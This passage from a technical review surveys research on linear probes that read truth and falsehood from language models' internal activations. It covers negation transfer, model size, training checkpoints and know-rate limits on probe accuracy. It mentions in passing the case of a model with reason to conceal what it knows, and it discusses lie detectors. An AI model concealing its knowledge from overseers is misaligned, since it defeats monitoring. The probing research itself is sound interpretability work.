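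As reported earlier, the mass-mean direction from plain city statements had an NIE of 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B. In the paper's first version, the reverse test gave 0.81, and adding negated city statements to the training data raised the two effects to 0.85 and 0.95. So a direction learned from geography changes how the model judges Spanish vocabulary, which is strong evidence that the model uses something these subjects have in common.

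The control direction had a larger effect in this test than the paper suggests. Marks and Tegmark describe its effect as much smaller than that of the truth directions, which is right for logistic regression, where it was 0.05 and 0.06. But the mass-mean direction from "likely" reached 0.68 on false statements, close to the 0.77 of the city direction, and 0.59 on true ones. Perhaps this is because the correct translation is usually also the more probable one, so pushing towards "likely" text helps with these statements in particular. Either way, the transfer results are stronger evidence against the likelihood explanation than the interventions are.

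In the revised paper, the advantage of mass-mean probing over logistic regression almost disappears at 70B, so the choice of probing method seems to matter less in the larger model. The paper reports no interventions on the 7B model, the smallest, so we can't tell from the causal evidence whether it uses its truth direction less than the larger models do or has no such direction.

### Do larger models have more general concepts?

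Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent increasingly general concepts as they grow. On this view, a small model mostly represents surface features, which can be enough to separate true statements from false ones in one dataset but not in another. A medium-sized model represents intermediate concepts, such as whether two things are closely associated, as Beijing and China are. A large model may represent something like truth, a property that very different statements can share.

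Marks and Tegmark weigh this against other reasons why the directions from two datasets might not line up. The model may have no truth feature, only various features that happen to correlate with truth. It may also represent the truth of negated sentences, of comparisons and so on as separate features. They favour a mixed explanation, in which the model has a common truth feature as well as other features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. Adding negations to the probe's training data breaks these accidental correlations and makes interventions stronger, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, a smaller model could have the common feature too, and the change with size may be in how prominent that feature is.

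A similar progression happens across the layers of a single model. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one for negated statements. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and eventually they line up. Poulis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B by splitting the variation related to truth into a part that reverses when a sentence is negated and a general part that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing part accounted for about 0.38 of this variation and the general part for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, and by the middle layers the general part dominated. An 8B model can therefore form a general truth direction for simple facts. A larger model has more layers in which to form one, and comparing models at one fixed layer can make a difference in depth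 look like a difference in ability.

Marks and Tegmark's evidence for the size effect comes from three models in one family, tested on very simple statements. That is enough to suggest a trend but not to locate a threshold. Other things also change with size. The 70B model took far more computation to train than the 7B model, and its activations have 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096, so a linear probe on it has twice as many weights to adjust. The extra weights make it easier to fit one dataset well, but it is hard to see why they would help the probe transfer to another.

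### Places and dates

If larger models have more general concepts, the effect should extend beyond truth. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran a comparable study on the same three LLaMA-2 models. They fed in place names and used linear probes, which predicted numbers instead of choosing between true and false, to predict the coordinates from the activation at the last token. They did the same for the years historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. Each of the six datasets has about 20,000 to 40,000 entries.

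They report R², the share of the variation in the real coordinates or dates that the probe's predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. To test transfer, they left an entire country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the training data, then tested the probe on it. They scored each held-out entry by its "proximity error", the share of all entries whose predictions land closer to that entry's correct answer than its own prediction does. A perfect probe scores 0 on this measure, and random guessing scores 0.5.

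| Dataset | R² at 7B | R² at 13B | R² at 70B | Held-out error at 7B | Held-out error at 13B | Held-out error at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.119 |
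| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

R² rises with model size in every row. It rises least for world places, where the dataset only includes entries with at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years, and much more for New York schools and churches and for headlines. We would expect this if the main difference in larger models is that they know more obscure facts.

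Model size has a less uniform effect on how well probes transfer. When a country is left out of the probe's training data, the error for places in that country is about the same at 7B and 70B, and the error for held-out US states hardly changes. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probes put the missing countries in roughly the right position relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. They take this as weak evidence that the model represents location, while the probe memorises how to convert that representation into latitude and longitude. If so, a larger model wouldn't help much with the conversion. Probes for dates transferred well at every model size. At 7B, the error for historical figures was 0.129 when their century was in the training data and 0.133 when it wasn't.

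So there is little sign here that the 7B model lacks general concepts of place and time which the 70B model has. The comparison with truth isn't exact, because predicting a coordinate for a new country requires the probe to extrapolate, while a truth probe only needs to separate true statements from false ones. But these results do count against a general rule that small models only represent surface features. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also provides evidence against this rule. It uses two of these datasets to fit curves and surfaces along which time and place vary in the activations of Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the three models.

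Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia, an older family of models, at six sizes between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy again rose with size, but it was much lower than in the LLaMA-2 models. They attribute the difference to Pythia having been trained on far less text.

### Negation in newer models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) comes closest to repeating the truth comparison on newer models. It tests whether probes generalise across logical negation on six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five in Llama-3.1-70B. They succeeded on all six only in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model.

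The trend held in both families, but a probe only needed an AUROC above 0.5 to count as a success. A probe at 0.55 would pass despite being too weak to be useful. The test mainly detects whether the truth direction reverses under negation, which is worth checking because Marks and Tegmark saw such reversals. In the older family, most of the change happens between 7B and 13B. The newer 8B model already does as well as the older 13B one, so 13 billion parameters isn't a general requirement.

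The same paper compares several simple kinds of probe and finds that the differences between them become negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards. Marks and Tegmark's interventions show roughly the same pattern, although the gap closed only at 70B. The choice of probe therefore needs more care with a small model, and the failure of a single method is weaker evidence about the model.

### Transfer to other tasks

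Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether probes still work when the task changes, for example from quiz questions to summaries, which is a larger change than negating a sentence. They used the chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B and 13B. They first trained a logistic regression probe on the 7B model with only TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82.3% accurate on new questions from that set but only 54.4% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63.3%. High accuracy on TruthfulQA alone is therefore not enough to show that a 7B model is sufficient.

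Then they trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on three kinds not in the training data: sentence completion, short factual answers and summaries. The results below are average accuracies for the same eight datasets.

| Method | 7B (%) | 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 72.7 |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5 | 73.9 |

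The larger model gained a little over three points with either probe, much less than the 15 points that logistic regression gained at 7B from more varied training data. A narrow training set can thus account for a good part of what looks like a small model's inability to support transfer. With the mass-mean probe, accuracy was higher in the larger model on six of the eight datasets and lower on two.

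The output baseline improved by nearly eight points, more than the probes did. The better probe beats it by 5.7 points at 7B but by only 1.2 at 13B. A more capable model can thus make a probe more accurate but less necessary, at least when the model has no reason to conceal what it knows. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not test a model larger than 13B.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that there is no universal geometry of truth. Logistic regression probes trained on one task widely failed on others, and the directions they found for different tasks were nearly at right angles. The failed transfer is more convincing evidence than the angles, because logistic regression tilts its direction, so two probes can point in different directions even if the model has one underlying truth feature. Still, the result limits how broadly Marks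 and Tegmark's interpretation applies. Their 70B model has a direction that works for cities, numbers and Spanish words, but that direction may not work for judging summaries or arguments.

### Gemma, Llama and the TruthV results

The most recent figures come from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*. Their method, TruthV, is not quite a probe, since it trains no classifier. It uses the fact that part of each transformer layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), computes its output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

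m = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ

The vectors v are the same for every text, but the weights k depend on the input. For a multiple-choice question, TruthV runs the model once per answer and records all the weights at the last token. Each vector's prediction is the answer for which its weight is largest. Most vectors do no better than chance, so TruthV uses 30 questions with known answers to find the best 0.1% and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

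The table gives average accuracy on ten datasets and the results on TruthfulQA alone. The baseline picks the answer the model assigns the highest probability.

| Models | Baseline, ten datasets (%) | TruthV, ten datasets (%) | TruthV, TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B → 9B | 49.3 → 52.1 | 70.3 → 78.4 | 69.4 → 79.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 7B → 13B | 41.7 → 44.2 | 66.0 → 70.2 | 70.1 → 70.4 |
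| Llama-3.2 3B → Llama-3.1 8B | 46.6 → 50.3 | 58.0 → 70.1 | 60.7 → 68.1 |

The larger model does better in every pair, though the two models in the last row come from different releases and so differ in more than size. NoVo, an earlier method that uses attention heads instead of MLP vectors, also improved with size, from 61.7% to 71.9% on Gemma-2 and from 57.8% to 62.8% on Llama-2. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that the signals for truth become more pronounced as models grow. The internal method's lead over the baseline also grew with size here, unlike in the study that asked the model directly. But answer probabilities are a weak baseline, since they also reflect how long an answer is and how common its wording is.

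These averages mostly measure performance on familiar kinds of question, because for nine of the ten datasets the 30 examples came from the dataset's own training set. TruthfulQA has no training set, so its examples came from a set of easy science questions. TruthfulQA is therefore the only column that measures transfer, and its gain from model size ranges from ten points in Gemma-2 to almost nothing in Llama-2.

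Liu, Huang and colleagues ran their more thorough transfer test only on the 2B Gemma model, selecting vectors with one dataset and applying them to the others. Every combination beat guessing, often by a wide margin. Vectors selected on dialogue questions scored 55.3% on science questions with eight options, where guessing gives 12.5%. But vectors selected on the science questions themselves scored 74.7%. So even a 2B model has some internal signals of correctness that carry over from one kind of question to another.

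## Do newer or longer-trained models of the same size work better?

On the negation test in the last section, Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the older and larger Llama-2-13B. Meta released the two generations a year apart, in July 2023 and July 2024. Several things change between generations, and only some of them help a model judge whether a statement is true, so this result doesn't show that newer models are always better for probing.

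### What changes with the release date

Newer models are usually trained on more text. Meta reports about 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 and about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. That is roughly 290 tokens per parameter for Llama-2-7B and 1,900 for Llama-3.1-8B. Developers have also got better at filtering out poor text. A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears more often in its training data, and longer training may also teach it to track whether statements are true.

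The knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, also tends to be later in newer models. Meta gives September 2022 for Llama 2 and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. This matters only for things that happened or changed around or after the cutoff, and most truth datasets avoid these in favor of stable facts, such as that a salmon is a fish. Statements about companies are more likely to be affected. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) lists "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" among its true examples, but Facebook only took that name in October 2021. A probe could get this sentence wrong because the model's training text is too old.

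A newer model is also more likely to have seen the test itself (contamination), which can make it look better than it is, even though more training text can also bring real improvement. Azaria and Mitchell published their statements in 2023, after Llama 2's cutoff but before Llama 3.1's. If a model has memorised a file that gives a label after each sentence, its activations at the end of a sentence may encode the label just because the label comes next. A probe would then seem to find a judgement that the model never made. T0's exposure to test examples, mentioned earlier, had a similar effect on its output accuracy.

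### Two models of nearly the same size

Azaria and Mitchell probed two models of nearly the same size, Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, which Meta released in 2022. Both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The dataset has 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science. For most topics, Azaria and Mitchell took true statements from a table and made false ones by replacing a value with one from another row, such as by giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning the facts of the test topic.

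On OPT, the 20th layer worked best of the five tested, with an average accuracy of 71%. Accuracy was 81% for statements about cities and companies but only 61% for animals and 62% for elements. The paper gives a range of 71% to 83% depending on the model, so the upper figure must belong to Llama-2-7B. Contamination can't explain the 12-point difference, because the dataset is newer than the training text of both models. Llama 2's later training cutoff can't explain much of it either, since most of the statements are about things that rarely change. The most likely cause is that Llama 2 was trained on better text, and several times as much of it.

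OPT was nearly useless at judging whether statements were true when Azaria and Mitchell asked it directly. Its accuracy never exceeded 52% without worked examples, and averaged 54% with three or five. A researcher who screened models this way would have rejected OPT, although its activations held a fair amount of information about which statements were true.

But a later release date doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models further on the diaries of invented people, which the models can't have seen before, then asked for all the entries by one person. With the largest sets of diaries, an OPT model with 125 million parameters clearly beat a Pythia model with 160 million, although Pythia came out about a year later. The study tested what the models wrote and didn't use probes, but it shows that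 models of similar size can differ in how well they learn and retrieve the same facts.

### Negation in two generations of Llama

The negation results come from *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, in which Yuntai Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements ("The salmon is a fish") and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The statements covered animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, science facts, inventors' home countries and Spanish–English translations. They used logistic regression, the mass-mean probe, a support vector machine (a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes) and a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's.

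The table sets their results beside the amount of training. Training compute follows from the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10²³ operations) | Topics with transfer, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 290 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 | 150 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 1,900 | 7 | 4 |
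| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 | 210 | 63 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned versions passed on the same number of topics as the base models, except at 70B. Tokens per parameter predict the results poorly, since Llama-3.1-70B was trained on fewer per parameter than Llama-2-7B. Total training compute matches the ranking of the models better, although Llama-3.1-8B used more than four times as much as Llama-2-13B and passed on no more topics. Bao and colleagues relate their results to general capability as measured by standard benchmarks, and Cooney found a similar relationship for lie detectors.

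In an appendix, they also tested Mistral-7B, which Mistral AI released two months after Llama 2. Its probes transferred on four topics, though only barely on science facts. Mistral-7B is almost the same size and age as Llama-2-7B, yet their results on this test differ as much as those of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So the improvement doesn't require a year's progress. It's hard to say what it does require, because Mistral AI hasn't published how much text it trained the model on.

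The counts are also hard to interpret because success only requires an AUROC above 0.5, which a useless probe will reach about half the time. If the topics were independent, a useless probe would pass on at least four of the six about a third of the time, so a count of four is weak evidence by itself that a probe works. A count of zero is more informative, since a useless probe would fail on all six only once in 64 tries. The probes on Llama-2-7B therefore probably did not score below 0.5 by chance. The most likely explanation is that truth was readable but reversed under negation, which would be a different shortcoming from not knowing the facts.

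The paper's own control experiment also shows that its threshold for success in the negation test is low. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, then trained and tested probes on affirmative statements about animal classes. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and for the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. With the trained weights, all four probes scored 1.0. This is good evidence that the information comes from the model's training and not from the probes. But the 0.58 from a model with random weights would have counted as a success in the negation test.

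The choice of layer may have put Llama-2-7B at a disadvantage. For each topic, Bao and colleagues calculated the ratio of the distance between true and false statements to the spread within each group, and picked the layer where it was highest. In Llama-3.1-8B the ratio peaked clearly at layer 12, but in Llama-2-7B it peaked only for translations. But they calculated the ratio over affirmative, negated and compound statements together. If the direction from false to true is opposite for affirmative and negated statements, the differences cancel, and the ratio is low even though true and false statements separate well within each kind. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that truth isn't represented, and it gives little guidance on which layer to probe.

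Meta also changed the text filtering and the tokenizer between the two generations. The tokenizer's vocabulary grew from about 32,000 entries to 128,000, so the token counts are not strictly comparable. Llama 3.1's training data may include some of the statements, since they go back to datasets from 2023, and Bao and colleagues did not test for this contamination. They also rounded the 70B models' weights to 8 bits to fit the models into memory, which is more likely to have hurt their performance than helped it.

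Llama-3.1-8B is capable enough for probes to work on more than negation. Probes trained on simple statements transferred to statements joined with "and" or "or", usually better with "and", and to quiz questions and exam questions in many subjects. Including a few wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues then had the model generate 20 answers to each trivia question and kept only those that the probe rated as probably true. This removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, raising accuracy from 55% to 64%. Mistral-7B, which had done about as well on negation, had more trouble with some of these tasks. On yes/no questions about a passage, its probes got worse when the prompt listed the possible answers, which Bao and colleagues attributed to the model's weakness.

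### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Bao and colleagues designed the negation test partly as a reply to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). Levinstein and Herrmann had rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA-30B, a first-generation Llama model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They added 10,000 statements about capitals, trained ten probes for each test and kept the most accurate. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second round, they added negated statements from one topic to the training data and tested on negated statements from the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

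| Statements tested | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated science facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated science facts, with negations in training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, with negations in training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing gives roughly 50% accuracy. A probe that ranks statements well but sets its threshold in the wrong place would fall towards 50%, not to 37%, so the probes must have rated many true negations below false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that goes along with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth. They also doubted that training with labels could reliably avoid such features.

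Bao and colleagues disagree and attribute the inconsistency to the model. They used the same probes throughout and got better transfer from more capable models, including with the type of neural-network probe that had failed on LLaMA-30B. This shows that the model matters, but in their weaker models the choice of probe also made a difference. The probe's training data matters too. When Levinstein and Herrmann changed it and kept the model fixed, accuracy on negated science facts rose by up to 23 points.

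Their second round was a rather weak test of what better training can do. When they tested on science facts, only 550 of about 16,600 training statements were negated, so a probe could get 97% of its training data right while ignoring negation. Levinstein and Herrmann thought more negated examples would probably produce better probes.

The two groups also probed different layers. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layer and two others close to it, while Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 of 80 in the largest. As Roger suggested for GPT-J, the last layers may be devoted mostly to predicting the next token. LLaMA-30B is more than twice as large as Llama-2-13B and was trained with more compute, so it should have done at least as well if capability were all that mattered. The use of late layers is a plausible reason why it didn't, although science facts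 may also be one of the topics on which Llama-2-13B failed. Bao and colleagues didn't test LLaMA-30B, and running their probes on its middle layers would be the obvious way to check whether the choice of layer explains the difference.

### Why facts come before truth

Researchers can separate the effect of training length from everything else that developers change by following one model through its training, but not by comparing different models. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the small networks described earlier, which learned their facts long before a probe could separate true sequences from false ones. The simplest of these networks, which has a fixed attention pattern and one trainable matrix, helps explain why the facts came first.

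Suppose the network reads "France, Paris, Japan" and has to predict "Tokyo", having already had to predict "Paris" after "France". With 512 possible attributes, guessing gives a loss of 9 bits per attribute, and memorising the right one removes nearly all of that loss. Tracking truth reduces the loss by only about 0.08 bits when 99% of the sequences are true. The incentive to memorise is therefore about a hundred times stronger.

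Memorising also has to come first because the truth signal is built from it. Let x be the subject and y the attribute that follows it, let g(x) be the correct attribute for x, and let g⁻¹(y) be the subject to which y really belongs. After training, the first pair contributes this sum to the activation:

ζ = β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y) − α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y))

The vectors u and e represent a word as a possible output and as an input, and the α and β are positive numbers. For "France, Paris", the first two terms are both about Paris and the last two are both about France, so they largely cancel. For "France, Rome", the sum contains Paris minus Rome, and Italy minus France, so nothing cancels. If all the α and β equal 1, the squared length of ζ is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one. Without the stored link from France to Paris, the network would have nothing to compare with "Rome".

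Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. ζ takes up less of the common length in a true sequence than in a false one, so the network predicts "Tokyo" more confidently when the sequence is true. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a slightly simplified version, three large training steps are enough to build this structure. The first two improve the prediction of the first attribute and store the links. The third improves the prediction of the second attribute and adds the part that connects "Paris" back to "France".

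This also explains why the full network needed some false text and the simple version didn't. The simple version always averages over all the words it has read, so it always forms the comparison. A full network can learn which words to attend to. If the text is always true, the first pair doesn't help predict "Tokyo" and only adds noise, so training shifts the attention to "Japan" alone. The activation at that point then has no information about whether the first pair was right. Very little false text prevents this. The truth signal still appeared when one sequence in 1,000 was false, though it took longer.

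The signal also appeared at several network widths. The main exception was the narrowest network, which had 32 numbers per activation. Small transformers trained on English sentences about real people and places learned in the same order. Azaria and Mitchell had already argued that models need some notion of truth to predict what comes next. They expected a false statement to be followed by a correction, such as a remark that people used to believe it, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues expect it to be followed by more false statements. If the training text followed either pattern, noticing the first false statement would help a model predict the text after it.

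### Checkpoints of real models

Large models follow this sequence less clearly. Ravfogel and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B using checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that EleutherAI has released. They gave each checkpoint a series of statements that were either all true or all false, followed by a final statement to complete. They measured how often the model completed the final statement correctly and trained a probe to tell whether the earlier statements were true.

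| Training step | Correct completions (%) | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5 | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.802 |
| 110,000 | 84.9 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.831 |

In Pythia, the probe improves while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia's training data keeps introducing new facts, whereas the small networks were trained on the same ones repeatedly. It is therefore hard to tell whether Pythia gets better at encoding truth or the probe improves only because the model knows more facts. They also found that the signal in Pythia builds up gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalisation creates it.

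Most of the improvement comes early. The AUROC reaches 0.754 after 14% of training and gains only 0.03 between step 60,000 and the end. The small fluctuations late in training probably mean little, because the untrained network at step 0 scored 0.383, where a perfect measurement would give about 0.5. Modern models might still gain from longer training despite this levelling-off. Pythia-6.9B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Llama-2-7B was trained on, and Ravfogel and colleagues consider it undertrained for its size.

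Models don't improve steadily over much longer training runs either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. These models trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the "Chinchilla" rule recommends for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. One test measures whether a model judges claims by what is true or by what sounds true. The prompt contains labelled examples where the two agree, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, which is labelled false. The model then judges claims where they disagree, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which sounds false but is true.

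Wen and colleagues found that models switched back and forth between the two during training, which they call mode-hopping. The same happened on their other tests. In one, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to do the next sum instead of continuing the series. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on common benchmarks stayed stable, so a researcher who happened to pick the middle checkpoint couldn't have spotted the problem from those benchmarks.

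One more training step hardly changed the models' answers, which suggests that the switches aren't just random variation between steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses. Consistent with this, they could steer OLMo3-32B towards either behaviour on the sums by choosing what text to continue training it on. Larger models did better on the tests than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens, but no better than smaller ones trained with the same amount of compute.

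The final checkpoint isn't always the best one to build on. Wen and colleagues took two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that had done badly, and trained both further on mathematics. The earlier one scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the later one 29.8%. But performance on one test was usually a poor predictor of performance on another, so a checkpoint that does arithmetic well may still judge statements by what sounds true.

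These tests all examined the models' answers, so they don't show what happens to the truth direction when a model switches. The model might keep a usable representation of truth but temporarily rely on something else, in which case a probe would still work, or the representation itself might weaken. Probes on neighbouring checkpoints could distinguish these possibilities, and the developers of OLMo3 and Apertus have released the necessary checkpoints. The probe would need surprising truths as well as obvious ones, because a probe trained only on obvious statements can also learn what sounds true.

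## How many of the tested facts must the model know?

Model size, generation and length of training affect how well probes work largely through what the model has learned. A researcher can measure that knowledge directly by giving the model the tested facts as unfinished sentences. The share it completes correctly is called the know-rate.

### Counting what a model knows

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Francesco Vicidomini measured the know-rate of 14 small models, meaning the share of tested facts that each model knew. The facts came from CounterFact, a collection of factual sentences that end with the answer. Some of the facts are well known and others are obscure, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. Each model was given 200 of these sentences without their answers and continued each one for up to eight tokens, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy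 decoding). A fact counted as known if the continuation contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 64 of the 200 right, a know-rate of 32%. The other models scored between 26% and 42%.

Vicidomini treats these figures as lower bounds. A model may know someone's mother tongue but write something else first and run out of tokens before naming it, or word the answer in a way the automatic check misses. Models from different families also tend to continue sentences differently, so he advises against comparing know-rates between families. Lucky guesses, however, raise the figures, since a model that writes "French" whenever it is unsure will sometimes be right.

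He then probed the models with pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For comparison, he used 45 pairs about common facts, including capitals and chemical symbols. The table gives the AUROC in Qwen2.5-1.5B for a single direction computed from the differences within pairs and for a logistic regression probe on the full activations.

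| Statements | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs, common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs, CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs, CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Both methods do much better on the common facts. Vicidomini takes the widening gap mentioned earlier as a sign that truth spreads over more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap grows only from 0.051 to 0.062 and he puts the sampling error of one AUROC on 250 pairs at about 0.022. The much larger gap in the last row probably comes from fitting one direction to two different kinds of statement, as he says.

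Results from the other models are inconclusive. Vicidomini reports that the gap shrinks within each family as the know-rate rises. The two Llama models fit this, but in his figures the gap is larger at the higher know-rate for the two Granite models and the two versions of Gemma-2-2B. The instruction-tuned Gemma has a slightly lower know-rate than the base model (34% against 36%) and a far smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). The full probe's AUROC follows the know-rate more closely. In the Qwen family, it is 0.762 at a know-rate of 28% and 0.883 at 40%.

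The table also compares different datasets rather than known and unknown facts of the same kind. Vicidomini checked only informally, on a handful of prompts, that the model knows the common facts. A better test would score the 64 facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B completed correctly and the other 136 separately, because both groups come from the same source and have similar wording.

### The limit that a low know-rate sets

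Suppose that a model knows a share k of the tested facts, that its activations carry no signal about the rest, and that half the statements are true. Even a perfect probe must then guess on the unknown facts, where it will be right half the time. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

The limit on the AUROC is higher. A perfect probe gives high scores to true statements about known facts, low scores to false statements about known facts, and middling scores to everything else. Now draw one true and one false statement at random. If the model knows the fact behind at least one of them, the probe ranks the two correctly, because a known truth scores above every false statement and a known falsehood scores below every true one. The ranking is a coin toss only if the model knows neither fact, which happens with probability (1 − k)². Half of those tosses go wrong, so

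AUROC = 1 − (1 − k)²/2

At k = 0.32, the highest possible accuracy is 0.66 and the highest possible AUROC is 1 − 0.68²/2, or about 0.77.

| Share of facts known | Highest accuracy | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 32% | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The share of the tested facts a model must know therefore depends on the measure. Knowing 55% of them is enough for an AUROC of 0.9, but 90% accuracy requires knowing 80%.

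The higher AUROC limit applies only if the probe gives unknown statements intermediate scores. If it scores every statement with full confidence, even when guessing, the limit drops to (1 + k)/2, the same as for accuracy. The lower limit also applies when researchers compare only the true and false versions of the same fact, because the model then knows both or neither.

### Why real probes exceed the limit

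The full probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 0.854 on CounterFact, and even the single direction reached 0.792, both above the limit of 0.77. The full probe exceeds the limit in 12 of the 14 models (all except OLMo-2-1B and Phi-2), so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The know-rate of 32% may be an underestimate. The formula allows an AUROC of 0.854 only if the model knows about 46% of the facts. Chance variation in a sample of 200 prompts could account for six or seven percentage points of the difference, but hardly for all 14. A more likely reason is that completing a sentence is harder than judging one, because the model has to produce the answer rather than just recognise whether a given answer is right.

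Unknown facts probably also carry some signal. A model that has never encountered a particular Giuseppe Bianchi can still tell from the name that his mother tongue is more likely Italian than Finnish. A probe trained with labels might also learn that some answers are true more often than others in a particular dataset. In both cases the probe scores above chance on facts the model doesn't know.

Researchers can try to remove such hints by inventing the subject matter. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses synthetic statements that are neither true nor false as a stand-in for facts the model doesn't know. It lists the need to validate this substitute among its limitations. An invented name may well offer fewer hints than an obscure real one, so a probe that finds nothing in the synthetic statements could still find something in real facts the model doesn't know.

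Alternatively, a researcher can drop the facts that the model doesn't know, which raises k. Vicidomini did something similar when he computed a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact and kept only the kinds with an AUROC above 0.6. In OLMo-2-1B, 13 kinds passed, and the arrangement of their directions relative to each other was much more reproducible between samples than that of all 33, with a correlation of 0.905 instead of 0.586. But this filter uses the strength of the truth signal itself, so some of the gain in reproducibility is expected from the selection alone. Filtering by the model's completions, before looking at any activations, avoids this circularity.

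### What a probe adds to the model's own answers

If a model knows a fact, researchers can often just ask for it. A probe is useful to the extent that it does better than reading the answer from the model's output, and the size of that improvement depends heavily on how researchers read the output.

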